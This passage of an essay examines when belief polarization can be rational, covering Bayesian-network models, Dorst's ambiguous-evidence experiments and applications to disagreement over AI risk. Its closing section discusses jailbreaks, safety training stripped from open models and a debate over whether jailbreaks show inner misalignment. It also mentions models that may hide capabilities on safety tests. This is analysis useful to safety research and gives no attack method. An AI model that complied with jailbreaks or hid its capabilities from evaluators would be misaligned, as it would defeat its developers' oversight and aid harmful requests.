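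To find out which situations allow them, they drew Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each factor to whatever depends on it. A claim, some evidence and at most one extra factor give eight diagrams to consider, which fall into two families.

In five of them, background beliefs can affect the evidence only through the claim. For example, two doctors who disagree about a patient's family history may start with different estimates of the chance that the patient has a disease. If a test responds only to the disease, a positive result must still move both estimates in the same direction.

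In the other three networks, the extra factor can affect the evidence without going through the claim. For example, the color Smith is playing affects what the board looks like but not how good he is. These networks allow divergence but do not guarantee it. When Jern and colleagues filled them with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each of several set-ups, the two simulated people diverged in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials. Random probabilities are not a sample of real disputes, but the result shows that divergence does not depend on carefully chosen values.

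### Two doctors and one test

In an invented case based on one of their examples, a patient has either disease 1 or disease 2. A test has an 80% chance of coming back positive if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. Otherwise the chance is 20%. Two doctors know this. Doctor A thinks there is a 60% chance of disease 1 and a 90% chance of low blood sugar. Doctor B puts these chances at 40% and 10%.

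For Doctor A, the probability of a positive test is

- under disease 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- under disease 2: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

Doctor A's likelihood ratio is about 2.8, so a positive test raises A's probability of disease 1 from 60% to 81%. Doctor B's likelihood ratio is the inverse, so the same result lowers B's probability from 40% to 19%. The gap between their log-odds grows from 0.8 to 2.9.

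A doctor whose background beliefs differ from Doctor A's will move in the opposite direction only if they think high blood sugar is more likely than low. A doctor who thought the chance of low blood sugar was 60% would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and would move in the same direction as Doctor A, though less far.

Some background beliefs can never reverse the direction in which a finding shifts someone's view. Doubts about whether a study is sound, for example, only weaken its effect. Two people can diverge after a single finding only if they disagree about something that changes which answer the finding supports.

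The doctors would do best to measure the patient's blood sugar. If it is low, both should use a likelihood ratio of 4 for the positive test, which puts Doctor A at 86% and Doctor B at 73%. They would still disagree, but by no more in log-odds than before the test.

### A rational reading of the death penalty experiment

Jern and colleagues gave two explanations of how the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment could have polarized rationally. In one, readers assume that researchers tend to find what they already believe. A study then reaches the correct answer 90% of the time if most experts are right about deterrence, but is equally likely to come out either way if most are wrong, because their bias works against the truth.

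Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is 80% confident that it does not deter murder, and also expects most experts to disagree with him. They then both read two studies, one on each side. This split has a 50% chance of occurring if most experts are wrong, but only an 18% chance if they are right, so it is evidence that they are wrong. Alice and Bob each think most experts probably disagree with them, so each becomes more confident in their own view.

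This explanation doesn't fit the participants well. The 1979 experimenters chose students who thought the research supported their own view. If Alice and Bob each thought there was an 80% chance that the experts agreed with them, the same calculation would bring them closer together, with Alice falling to 69% and Bob rising to 31%.

The other explanation works even if students trust the experts. Suppose the deterrent effect could be very weak, fairly weak, fairly strong or very strong, and that the two stronger levels count as deterrence. Alice gives these levels probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. One study finds a very weak effect and the other a very strong one. The two middle levels now look unlikely, because both studies would have to be wrong for either to be true. That leaves mainly the two extremes. Alice thought a very strong effect was six times as likely as a very weak one,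 whereas her overall odds on deterrence were only 4 to 1, so she becomes more confident in deterrence. Bob, whose probabilities are the reverse of Alice's, becomes less confident. This explains the students' divergence only if they read the studies as reporting effects at opposite extremes.

Jern and colleagues also analyzed an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people read that church leaders had covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. The more religious readers became more certain of their faith, and the less religious became less certain. A believer who expects the world to challenge Christians may see such a story as what would happen if Christianity were true, so a single piece of evidence can make beliefs diverge. One could apply the same model to a safely contained nuclear breakdown or to a jailbreak.

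The table shows how confident Alice and Bob are in each claim before and after the evidence, using the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose.

| Extra factor | What it affects | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most experts believe | The evidence only | 80% to 88% | 20% to 12% |
| Strength of the deterrent | Whether the claim is true, and the evidence | 80% to 85% | 20% to 15% |
| Religious worldview | How likely the claim is, and what evidence to expect if it is true | 82% to 87% | 18% to 14% |

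Lord and his colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to rate an unwelcome study as worse. They objected to students then using the evidence they had judged this way to strengthen the belief that shaped their judgment. In these models, Alice does this without making a mistake, but she keeps some probability that the study she discounts is right. A reader who dismissed the study entirely would become overconfident.

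Neither explanation accounts for the reversal in the 1979 experiment, because under either one a single study should move both camps toward its conclusion. Jern and colleagues note that the 1979 paper does not report how much the answers varied, so it is hard to know how much weight this discrepancy deserves.

### An experiment with assigned background beliefs

Nobody knows what the 1979 students assumed about experts or about the strength of the effect, so Jern and colleagues ran an experiment that supplied the background beliefs. They recruited 417 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a chart of how many earlier patients had each of four diseases. Two belonged to one invented class, "allozedic", and two to another, "hypozedic". Participants said which class a new patient's disease probably belonged to and how sure they were. They then saw two contradictory test results and answered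 again.

The right response depended on which diseases the tests named. Suppose the two hypozedic diseases have probabilities of 40% and 25%, the two allozedic ones have probabilities of 30% and 5%, and each test names the true disease 70% of the time. If one test names the 40% disease and the other names the 5% disease, the test naming the 5% disease is probably wrong, and confidence that the disease is hypozedic should rise from 65% to just over 80%. If the tests name the 25% and 30% diseases, that confidence should fall to 50%. In a control condition, the tests named only the two classes, so the results should have canceled out.

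Some participants first had to say which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate. Among them, 43% became surer when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition. When they should have become less sure, 63% did, compared with 39%. The differences were in the same direction and still statistically significant among participants who did not have to choose between the tests. But when those participants should have become surer, 40% became less sure, which was the most common response.

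The experiment shows that changing people's background beliefs changes how they respond to mixed evidence, even on a subject nobody has feelings about. It also shows that many people do not make the inference that would justify divergence.

In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 314 people. Again, when participants should have become surer, more of them did so than in the control condition (45% against 31%). But the researchers also measured how far people moved on a scale from -100 to 100. When people should have become less sure, their certainty fell by about 32 points relative to the control group. When they should have become surer, the difference was only about 2 points and not statistically significant.

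A second study, with 1,206 people, used stories about problems in the participants' home states, such as acidic lakes or a crop pest. Half the participants read that one possible answer would raise their taxes. The results were similar, and the personal cost had no detectable effect on how people revised their beliefs. A model in which people consider only two possibilities at a time fit their answers better than a model of ideal Bayesian reasoning.

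In this task, people's mental limits made them diverge less than they should have. AI experts might come closer to the ideal, since they have had years to connect their background beliefs to the evidence, but no one has tested this.

### Distrust of the people who produce the evidence

How much a reader trusts a source can affect what they conclude from almost any finding. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated communities of scientists who choose between two options, as doctors choose between treatments. The scientists know that the first option succeeds half the time and that the second is either slightly better or slightly worse. The second is in fact better. Every round, each scientist uses the option they believe is better, shares the results with everyone, and updates their beliefs.

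When the scientists trusted all data equally, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall then made the scientists trust each other's data less the more their beliefs differed. Across all the settings they tried, about half the runs ended in a split, 40% in agreement on the truth, and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer.

A split can begin while both sides are moving toward the truth. In one of their examples, a scientist who is 60% confident in the better option gets good results with it and rises to 88%. A colleague at 30% partly discounts those results and rises only to 45%. The gap has grown from 30 to 43 points, so the colleague will discount the next results more heavily. Once their beliefs are far enough apart, the colleague ignores the scientist's data and stops updating.

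This is a lasting disagreement but not divergence in the strict sense. In a harsher version of the model, scientists treat data from people they strongly disagree with as evidence for the opposite conclusion, and one group's credence ends up below 1% while the other's ends up above 99%. When trust declines with difference in belief but never reaches zero, the simulated scientists always agree eventually, though it takes them two or three times as long.

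O'Connor and Weatherall call this kind of distrust justifiable but do not claim it is individually rational. Scientists have to decide whose work to rely on, and someone who seems wrong about a great deal may well be a poor source. But everyone in the simulation is honest and competent, so the distrust there is always misplaced. O'Connor and Weatherall compare it to the dispute over whether Lyme disease persists after a short course of antibiotics. Researchers on both sides read the same papers and want to help patients, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects its opponents of serving industry. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers, whom both sides might trust, to review the evidence.

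Some skeptics of AI risk distrust AI companies in a similar way, and read a company's claim that its own model is dangerous as marketing. This distrust justifies giving the claim little weight. It justifies worrying less only if companies are more likely to make such claims when the danger is not real, for example because a company with a truly dangerous model would keep quiet about it.

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, studied a case where distrust seemed to have this stronger effect. They told some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, and compared them with the rest. Overall, the message increased acceptance of human-caused warming, and in Australia it had the largest effect on supporters of free markets. But the Americans who most strongly supported free markets accepted human-caused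 warming less, and trusted climate scientists less, if they had seen the message.

To explain this, Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network that included trust in climate scientists. It works much like the doctors' test. A consensus is likely if the scientists are trustworthy and warming is real, but also if they are untrustworthy and warming is not real, perhaps because they would collude. The fitted probability of a consensus in the second case was 84% for Americans and 48% for Australians.

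The American network puts the probability of a consensus below 5% if scientists are untrustworthy and warming is real. This assumption makes a consensus evidence against warming for distrustful people, but it is hard to see why anyone would believe it. If distrustful people merely expected scientists to announce a consensus whatever the truth, the announcement would not be evidence either way. The effect was also small. Free-market views changed the message's effect on acceptance differently in the two countries, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance, though the equivalent difference was significant for how much of the warming people attributed to humans. As Cook and Lewandowsky acknowledge, an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues found that a consensus message moved American conservatives more than liberals.

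### Whether the account explains too much

Even if a rational person could have diverged, the people who did may not have been rational. Jern and colleagues make this point about their own models, which they offer as explanations that the existing data cannot rule out. With enough freedom to choose the background belief, one could make almost any change of mind look rational. The background belief may also come from bias. A skeptic who distrusts safety researchers only because he dislikes their conclusions could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still have a poorly founded view.

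But the account rules out some changes in belief. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. No background belief can justify this, because if the gambler knows he will end up surer whatever happens, he should be surer already. This is an instance of a rule called Reflection.

The same check works on AI experts. A person can't rationally become more worried both when a model fails a safety test and when it passes the same test. Either reaction could be reasonable on its own, since a model that fails may be dangerous and one that passes may be hiding what it can do. Nor can a skeptic rationally find every pass reassuring while dismissing failures as uninformative, because if a failure is equally probable whether or not catastrophe is coming, so is a pass.

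Before a test, researchers could ask experts about their background beliefs and how each possible result would change their view of AI risk. If background beliefs explain the divergence, these answers should predict which way each expert's view moves, and experts who change their background beliefs should reinterpret the result. If an expert comes up with a background belief only after seeing an unwelcome result, biased processing is the more likely explanation.

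### Whether enough evidence must end the disagreement

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that seems to imply agreement in the long run. Suppose two people see the same endless series of observations and update on all of it by Bayes' rule. Suppose also that neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, including patterns that only the whole series could reveal. Then each should be certain that their forecasts of future observations will eventually become almost identical.

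The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and the two people's views may move apart for a long time first. It also guarantees agreement only about future observations, and people can agree about those while disagreeing about what causes them.

Suppose the two doctors' patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, and they repeat the test many times, with independent errors. About 80% of the results come back positive. Both doctors become sure that the patient has either disease 1 with low blood sugar or disease 2 with high blood sugar, but the test can't distinguish between the two. Doctor A ends up 93% confident that it is disease 1, and Doctor B 7%. They make the same forecast for every further test, and more testing won't bring them closer to agreeing on the disease.

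People will agree about the claim itself only if the observations eventually reveal whether it is true. The observations would do so if everyone knew exactly how often each kind of finding turns up when the claim is true and when it is false, and if those frequencies differed. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that even very slight uncertainty about these frequencies can leave people with a large and lasting disagreement.

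An invented example shows how this can happen. Two people both give AI catastrophe a probability of 20%, and both expect mostly alarming findings if it is coming and mostly reassuring ones if it is not. One is 99% sure that the share of alarming findings would settle at 70% if catastrophe is coming and at 30% if it is not. The other is 99% sure that those shares would be 80% and 20%. Each divides the remaining 1% among the other possible shares, including the other person's figures.

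After thousands of findings, the share settles at 70%. The first person expected exactly this share if catastrophe was coming, so their probability rises above 96%. The second person would have found 70% surprising whether or not catastrophe was coming, so their conclusion depends on which case they thought made it more likely. If they thought it three times as likely with catastrophe coming as without, they end up at 43% and stay there. Reducing their uncertainty from 1% to 0.01% would make no difference as long as that ratio stayed the same.

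Although 70% is much closer to 80% than to 20%, this doesn't always settle the disagreement. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that it depends on how quickly a person's probabilities fall as the surprises get larger. If they fall very fast, as in a bell curve, the nearer explanation becomes overwhelmingly more probable, and the disagreement disappears as the uncertainty shrinks. If they fall slowly, so that large surprises are still fairly plausible, a substantial disagreement can remain.

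AI experts have more than slight uncertainty of this kind. Nobody has data on how many alarming findings to expect if AI is heading for catastrophe, and the systems and tests keep changing. The skeptics and the concerned could therefore come to make the same forecasts about next year's models and still disagree about whether those models are leading to catastrophe.

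## The case that ambiguous evidence makes polarization predictable and rational

Two people with different background beliefs can diverge after the same finding, but neither can rationally expect in advance to move in a particular direction. Of the two invented doctors, Doctor A started out 60% confident of disease 1. The positive test that drove the doctors apart raised A's confidence to 81%, but a negative one would have lowered it to 35%. Doctor A gave a positive result a 55% chance, so the average of these two possible confidence levels, weighted by their chances, was still 60%.

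The same limit applies to other standard Bayesian models, even though *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that ideally rational people can move apart even when they share an endless stream of evidence. The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks real opinions do drift in predictable directions, and he argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that this drift can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous.

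### Why standard Bayesians cannot expect to drift

Reflection is the rule that your present credence should equal your best estimate of your future rational credence. For someone who will learn whether E is true and then update by Bayes' rule, it follows from the way probabilities add up:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The left side is the person's present credence in H. The right side is the average of the two credences they could end up with, weighted by how likely each now seems. If one result would raise their credence, the other must lower it by enough to keep this average equal to their present credence.

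Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70% chance of landing heads. One toss has a 60% chance of coming up heads, which would lower the probability that the coin is fair from 50% to 41.7%. Tails would raise it to 62.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is the original 50%.

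People's opinions often seem to break this rule. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no view on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning and statements true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so once he chose Oxford he could predict that he would come to accept it, even though his choice of university was not evidence about the distinction.

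Cohen might have expected Oxford to have the better arguments, in which case he should have leaned toward its view already. Dorst gives an example that is harder to explain this way. Nathan has no political opinions and gives a 50% chance to each of two claims, that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he gives a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. But he knows that people who become political usually accept both or reject both. Suppose he thinks he has a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are false. His future confidence that the claims are both true or both false should then average at least 56%, higher than his present 50%.

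Nathan could try to avoid breaking the rule by assuming from the start that the two issues are somewhat connected. Dorst proves that he would still break it on at least one of these claims if he expects his future opinions on the two issues to go together and does not expect to see the claims themselves as more opposed than he does now. A newcomer to the AI debate would be in the same position if people there tended to hold matching views on several separate questions.

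### Kelly's defense of unequal scrutiny

Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, had already defended people who become surer of their own side, and did so without rejecting Reflection. Kelly contrasts them with a dogmatist, who believes that the death penalty deters murder, infers that any evidence against this must be misleading, and ignores it. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist believes whichever one they happened to consult first.

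Most people pay more attention to unwelcome evidence, as Edwards and Smith found when they timed their readers. Kelly argues that this extra scrutiny can turn up real evidence. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighboring state without it. A believer in deterrence already has an explanation and stops there, while a doubter looks for another and may find a good one. How strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows, so a doubter who finds one should treat the comparison as weaker evidence for deterrence than the believer does. In Kelly's historical example, the idea that God designed living things lost some of its support once Darwin offered another explanation of why organisms suit their environments.

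An objection can be valid even if bias led someone to look for it. Someone who rejects an argument only because they dislike its conclusion is being dogmatic. But if the dislike makes them read more carefully and they find that a word changes its meaning halfway through, their objection is as good as anyone else's.

One objection is that beliefs would then depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. A person who first reads a study favoring deterrence comes to believe in it and looks for faults in the next study, which opposes it. The same person could end up doubting deterrence after reading the studies in the other order. Kelly replies that evidence in the broad sense includes the explanations a person has thought of, as well as the data. Two people who read the same studies in different orders may therefore have different evidence even though they have the same data. If they told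 each other every explanation they had found, the order should no longer matter.

Kelly's reply explains how each person's belief can fit their evidence, but that evidence may be lopsided. Kelly compares having such evidence to hearing about a man named Leopold only from someone who passes on the bad reports and leaves out the good ones. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that the reports were filtered. Kelly says people who know about belief polarization should likewise be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from unequal scrutiny.

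The defense therefore covers only people who don't know that they scrutinize unwelcome studies more closely. People who do know should expect to find flaws mainly in those studies, and when they search hard and find none, they should become less confident of their own view. The two effects would balance, as Reflection requires. AI researchers who have heard of confirmation bias would therefore need a different defense.

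### Doubting whether your credence is rational

Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that ambiguous evidence can make polarization both predictable and rational. Evidence is ambiguous, in Dorst's sense, if it is rational to be unsure how confident it is rational to be. You might know that you are 40% confident of something and still wonder whether 40% is right. In *Why Rational People Polarize*, Dorst imagines someone who flips a coin and says, with a slight grin, that you might want to think about heads. This could be a hint, a trick, or a trick on people who expect a trick, so it is hard to say whether you should be more or less than 50% confident of heads.

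Standard Bayesian models leave no room for this kind of doubt, because they assume that a rational person always knows what they have learned and what to conclude from it. Dorst drops this assumption but requires a rational update to satisfy the value of evidence. For any decision, before the update, you must expect

average payoff from choosing with your later credences ≥ average payoff from any one option chosen now

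This amounts to expecting your later credences to be at least as accurate as your present ones on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It also protects you from a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together lose money whatever happens.

Dorst proves two theorems about this condition for cases with finitely many possibilities. The first is that if evidence is never ambiguous, an update satisfies the condition exactly when it obeys Reflection, so a drift you can expect must be irrational. The second is that if evidence is sometimes ambiguous and at least one starting point satisfies the condition, then infinitely many starting points satisfy it while violating Reflection. An expected drift can therefore be rational if and only if evidence is sometimes ambiguous, though not every ambiguous finding causes a drift.

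The simplest example has two equally likely possibilities, one good and one bad. In the good case you become certain of it, and in the bad case you stay at 50%. Your credence never moves away from the truth, yet before the update you should expect your credence in the good case to average 75%. A standard Bayesian would object that in the bad case you learn that you did not become certain, so you should conclude that the case is bad. Dorst answers that you can't always tell what you have learned, and his theory depends on this answer.

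### The word search

Dorst's main example is a puzzle in which a solver briefly sees a string of letters with blanks, such as P-A-ET ("planet"), and has to judge whether an English word fits. Suppose that half the strings can be completed and the solver finds the word in half of those. She then finds a word a quarter of the time and is certain the string can be completed. The other three-quarters of the time she finds nothing, and in a third of those cases there is a word she missed.

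If she lowers her credence to 1/3 whenever she fails, her average credence is 1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 33.3% = 50%, as Reflection requires. If she lowers it only to 45% because she feels she might be missing something, the average is 1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 45%, or about 59%.

But a solver who is always at 45% after a failure is overconfident, since only a third of the strings she fails on contain a word. In Dorst's model, her credence after a failure should depend on whether the string looks as if it could be a word, which she cannot judge with certainty. It should be 1/3 if there is no word and 2/3 if there is one she missed. These credences average 44% over all her failures, close to the 45% above, but their accuracy is very different. In the table, error is the squared distance between her credence and the truth, and the error is 0.25 before she searches.

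| Case | Chance | Always 1/3 after failure | Always 45% after failure | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1/2 | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| Word missed | 1/4 | 33% | 45% | 67% |
| Word found | 1/4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average credence | | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Average squared error | | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In Dorst's model, her average credence rises because she moves further toward the truth when there is a word than when there isn't. She moves up 33 points on average in the first case and down 17 in the second.

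A credence of 2/3 is the right response only when there is a word, but Dorst argues that she can't infer the answer from her own credence because she can't be sure it is the rational one. This is plausible for a single puzzle. But if she were always rational, she would be above 50% exactly when there was a word, and would win every even-money bet. After enough puzzles with the answers revealed, she would notice this and treat a credence of 2/3 as proof of a word. Dorst's model is deliberately simple, and the upward drift also occurs in a wide class of less tidy models. Even so, ambiguity of this kind should shrink wherever people regularly find out whether their hunches were right. People forecasting an AI catastrophe get very little of that feedback.

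### The experiment

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers recruited online, excluding 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant was told about four fair coin flips and received one piece of evidence about each. Half did word searches, in two groups. In one group, the string of letters could be completed to make a word if the coin landed heads, and in the other, if it landed tails. Dorst predicted that the two groups' beliefs about how the coins had landed would diverge.

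The remaining participants saw marbles drawn from urns, which gave them evidence that was sometimes weak but never ambiguous. For one group, heads meant the urn held one black marble and one of another color, and tails meant it held two non-black marbles. A black marble proved heads, and any other marble should have lowered confidence in heads to 1/3. For the other group, heads and tails were swapped.

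After the word searches, average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the heads group and 36.3% in the tails group. After the marble draws, the averages were 54.6% and 48.1%. The gap was about 21 points with word searches and 6 with marbles, and the difference between these gaps was statistically significant. Contrary to Dorst's prediction, the heads group's average was not significantly higher with word searches than with marbles.

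The table compares average confidence in heads after the word searches with the figures from Dorst's model.

| Group | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads group, observed | 67% | 48% | 58% |
| Heads group, model | 83% | 33% | 58% |
| Tails group, observed | 48% | 25% | 36% |
| Tails group, model | 67% | 17% | 42% |

The heads group's overall average matches the model, but only because two errors cancel. Participants were less confident than the model implies when there was a word, and more confident when there wasn't. When no word fit, neither group's average moved significantly from 50%. Participants may have learned too little from failing to find a word.

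The theory also implies that people who miss a word should be more confident that one exists than people looking at a string with no solution. In the model, the difference is 33 points. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42% and 39% respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants who said they had found a word were far from certain that one existed, so Dorst also compared everyone who was less than 100% confident. Those averages were 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but Dorst had not planned this comparison.

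Another explanation does not need Dorst's kind of ambiguity. The urn group knew the chances of drawing each marble, but the word-search group did not know how good they were at finding words. A solver who thinks she finds 18% of the words that exist should be 45% confident that there is a word after failing to find one. If she actually finds half, her credence will average 59% over many puzzles, up from the 50% she starts each one with. An experimenter could predict this rise but she could not, and she would correct it once she learned her success rate. Dorst acknowledges that the experiment does not show that participants could predict their own polarization.

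### How small steps add up

Suppose the solver does 100 word searches, each tied to a different fair coin, and a string contains a word only if its coin lands heads. Before searching, she thinks there is a 46% chance that more than half the coins landed heads. In a typical run of Dorst's model, she finds 25 words, misses 25, and sees 50 strings with no word. Treating the coins as independent, she ends up about 97% confident that more than half landed heads. Someone whose strings contain words when the coins land tails would put that chance below 2%.

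Under the full value-of-evidence condition, the solver cannot confidently predict such a large shift. If she is 90% sure now that she will end up at least 90% confident, she can satisfy the condition only if she is already at least 81% confident. If every step in a series satisfies the condition, so does the whole series, so at least one step in such a predictable shift must violate it.

Dorst therefore weakens the condition to cover only decisions that depend on the question the solver cares about, which here is how the searches went and how the coins landed. While she can see the letter string, she wonders whether 1/3 or 2/3 is the right response. After each search she forgets the letters, which leaves her nothing to reconsider, so she keeps her credence and starts the next search. Each step should make her more accurate about the coins, yet with enough searches she can be almost certain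 at the outset that she will become almost certain that most of them landed heads.

Dorst thinks political opinions form in a similar way. One person's surroundings make them better at recognizing evidence that guns are dangerous, and another's make them better at recognizing evidence that guns protect people. The two may agree about each incident they discuss, but their overall views are based on far more incidents than they can remember or share.

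### Whether the solver should change her mind now

In a single word search, a solver who expects to become more confident should not raise her credence in advance. She knows the coin is fair, so she would be less accurate if she moved to 58% before looking. Her average credence will rise because she will recognize some of the words, which is no reason to think that words are more common.

The other half of the objection is that she can lose money on bets. Before the search, a bookmaker gives her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a word. After the search, she buys it back for whatever she now thinks it is worth. In Dorst's model, she gains 17 cents if there is no word, loses 17 if she misses one, and loses 50 if she finds one. On average, she loses about 8 cents a puzzle.

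Dorst proves that no pair of bets with fixed terms can guarantee a loss for an update that satisfies the condition. The bookmaker's trade is different, since its price follows her credence and she makes money on half the puzzles. But over hundreds of puzzles, she is practically certain to lose money overall. She can protect herself by refusing the first sale, but that means turning down a price she considers fair. She can also profit from ambiguity. If she can bet 50 cents for a $1 payout after each search, she earns an average of 25 cents a puzzle in Dorst's model, compared with 12.5 cents if her credence always drops to 1/3 after a failed search.

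The betting objection therefore shows that a single ambiguous update has a cost when other people can trade at her prices, but not that the update is irrational.

The objection is stronger against a long series. Even if only 45 of the 100 coins landed heads, the solver would typically end up about 90% confident that most of them had. She could have predicted this confidence, so she has little reason to trust it. Dorst replies that she doesn't know which of her 100 credences to lower, and should expect lowering any particular one to make her less accurate. But she can doubt her conclusion about the total without knowing which credences are wrong, as long as she stops treating her errors as unrelated. If she remembers her prediction, she should make this correction, as Kelly recommends.

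A standard Bayesian would say she should also have tracked how often strings that felt like words turned out to be words, and used that record to interpret the feeling. This would remove the ambiguity and therefore the drift. Dorst would answer that she can't always tell how a string felt. That is plausible for someone rushing through puzzles, but less plausible for an expert who takes notes and can reread the paper.

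### Looking for flaws in research

Searching for a flaw in a study is like searching for a word. If you find a flaw, you know how to respond, but if you don't, there may be no flaw or you may have missed it. In one of Dorst's examples, a reader is 25% confident of a claim and looks for flaws in a study supporting it. Their credence should fall to 20% if they find a flaw, fall to 23% if they miss one, and rise to 26% if there is none. Their expected credence after the search is 24.2%, so a single search should lower their confidence by less than a percentage point on average.

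Dorst argues that readers who want to be accurate have a reason to examine the study they disagree with, because they are most likely to find a flaw there and get a clear answer. In a simulation, two groups started at 50% confidence in a claim and repeatedly examined whichever of two studies they expected to make them more accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies against the claim, and the other in studies for it. After many choices, the first group averaged about 60% confidence and the second about 39%. The size of the split depended on how much the groups' abilities differed, a difference Dorst chose rather than measured.

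People's beliefs can also shift in a predictable direction without anyone looking for flaws in arguments, if good arguments are easier to recognize than bad ones. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being good, and its conclusion is 60% likely if the argument is good and 40% likely if it is bad. A listener becomes 90% confident that a good argument is good, but only 60% confident that a bad argument is bad. Their credence in the conclusion then rises from 50% to an average of 53%, so two people who hear arguments from opposite sides should expect to move apart.

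Lord and his colleagues found that considering the opposite reduces bias more than trying to be fair. This fits Dorst's theory, since considering the opposite gets people to search on both sides, but the biased processing account explains it equally well. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers could give AI experts some studies with planted flaws and some sound ones. If Dorst is right, experts who miss a planted flaw should still be more suspicious of that study than of a sound one. If experts who find no flaws are equally suspicious of both kinds of study, their doubts come from their prior view of the conclusion or from a general belief that they miss flaws.

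## How jailbreaks and other misbehavior by AI models are read

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Users were already jailbreaking chatbots in 2023, and people keep finding new methods as developers block the known ones. Both sides of the dispute over AI risk accept these facts but disagree about whether they have anything to do with catastrophe. Some skeptics find them mildly reassuring.

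### How well models resist jailbreaks

Models were still vulnerable in mid-2026. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, claims in its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that a few words can jailbreak every AI to date, and that people often find a way within hours of a model's release. The memo gives no success rates. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

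Users can remove the safety training from models that anyone can copy and modify, so they don't need a jailbreak. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) that this had been very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone." Jailbreaks are harder to interpret because the model still has its safety training when it misbehaves.

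### Misalignment, steering or robustness

Some of the concerned think jailbreaks show that training did not give models the values their developers intended. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes this argument from obviously harmful requests only. Nobody rewarded the model for granting such requests, the model can tell they are wrong, and companies have strong reasons to stop it from complying. Yet it complies when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way. The essay concludes that the model learned habits of refusing in familiar situations but never adopted the rule against helping people cause serious harm. That rule is simple and common in the training data, so models should have acquired it if they acquired human values easily. MIRI similarly writes that "AIs' superficially friendly personas aren't suggestive of underlying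 friendliness."

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope call jailbreaks "an AI control method" and take them as a sign that people can steer models. They argue that developers steer a model by training it and users steer it by prompting it, so a jailbroken model is still doing what a person wants. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

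Sam Marks, an AI researcher, objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that the developer wanted a model that would behave well whatever anyone typed. If a little pressure from a user defeats that aim, the developer has failed at alignment, even if the user got what they wanted. This is a good objection to treating jailbreaks as proof of control, but Belrose and Pope can still make the narrower point that the model did not pursue a goal of its own.

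On another view, jailbreaks are a problem of misuse and robustness, like break-ins to other software. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares safety training to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, where each patch stops one attack but leaves similar ones open. The paper also warns that current defenses fail to prevent loss of control, so it doesn't treat misuse and loss of control as unrelated.

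One commenter on the essay on inner misalignment points out that many jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. A model that believes the story is gullible, but its values may be fine. Another commenter notes that secure systems also have inputs that unlock them, such as passwords, and that they are secure because those inputs are hard to find. The essay's answer is that jailbroken models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. Researchers could check this part of the dispute by counting how many jailbreaks in a collection from real use depend on deceiving the model.

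One commenter who largely agreed with the essay said that a theorem proved jailbreaks cannot be eliminated, then retracted part of the claim after rereading the paper. Such a theorem would have weakened the essay's case. If every language model must be vulnerable to jailbreaks, then jailbreaks are equally probable whether alignment is hard or easy, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

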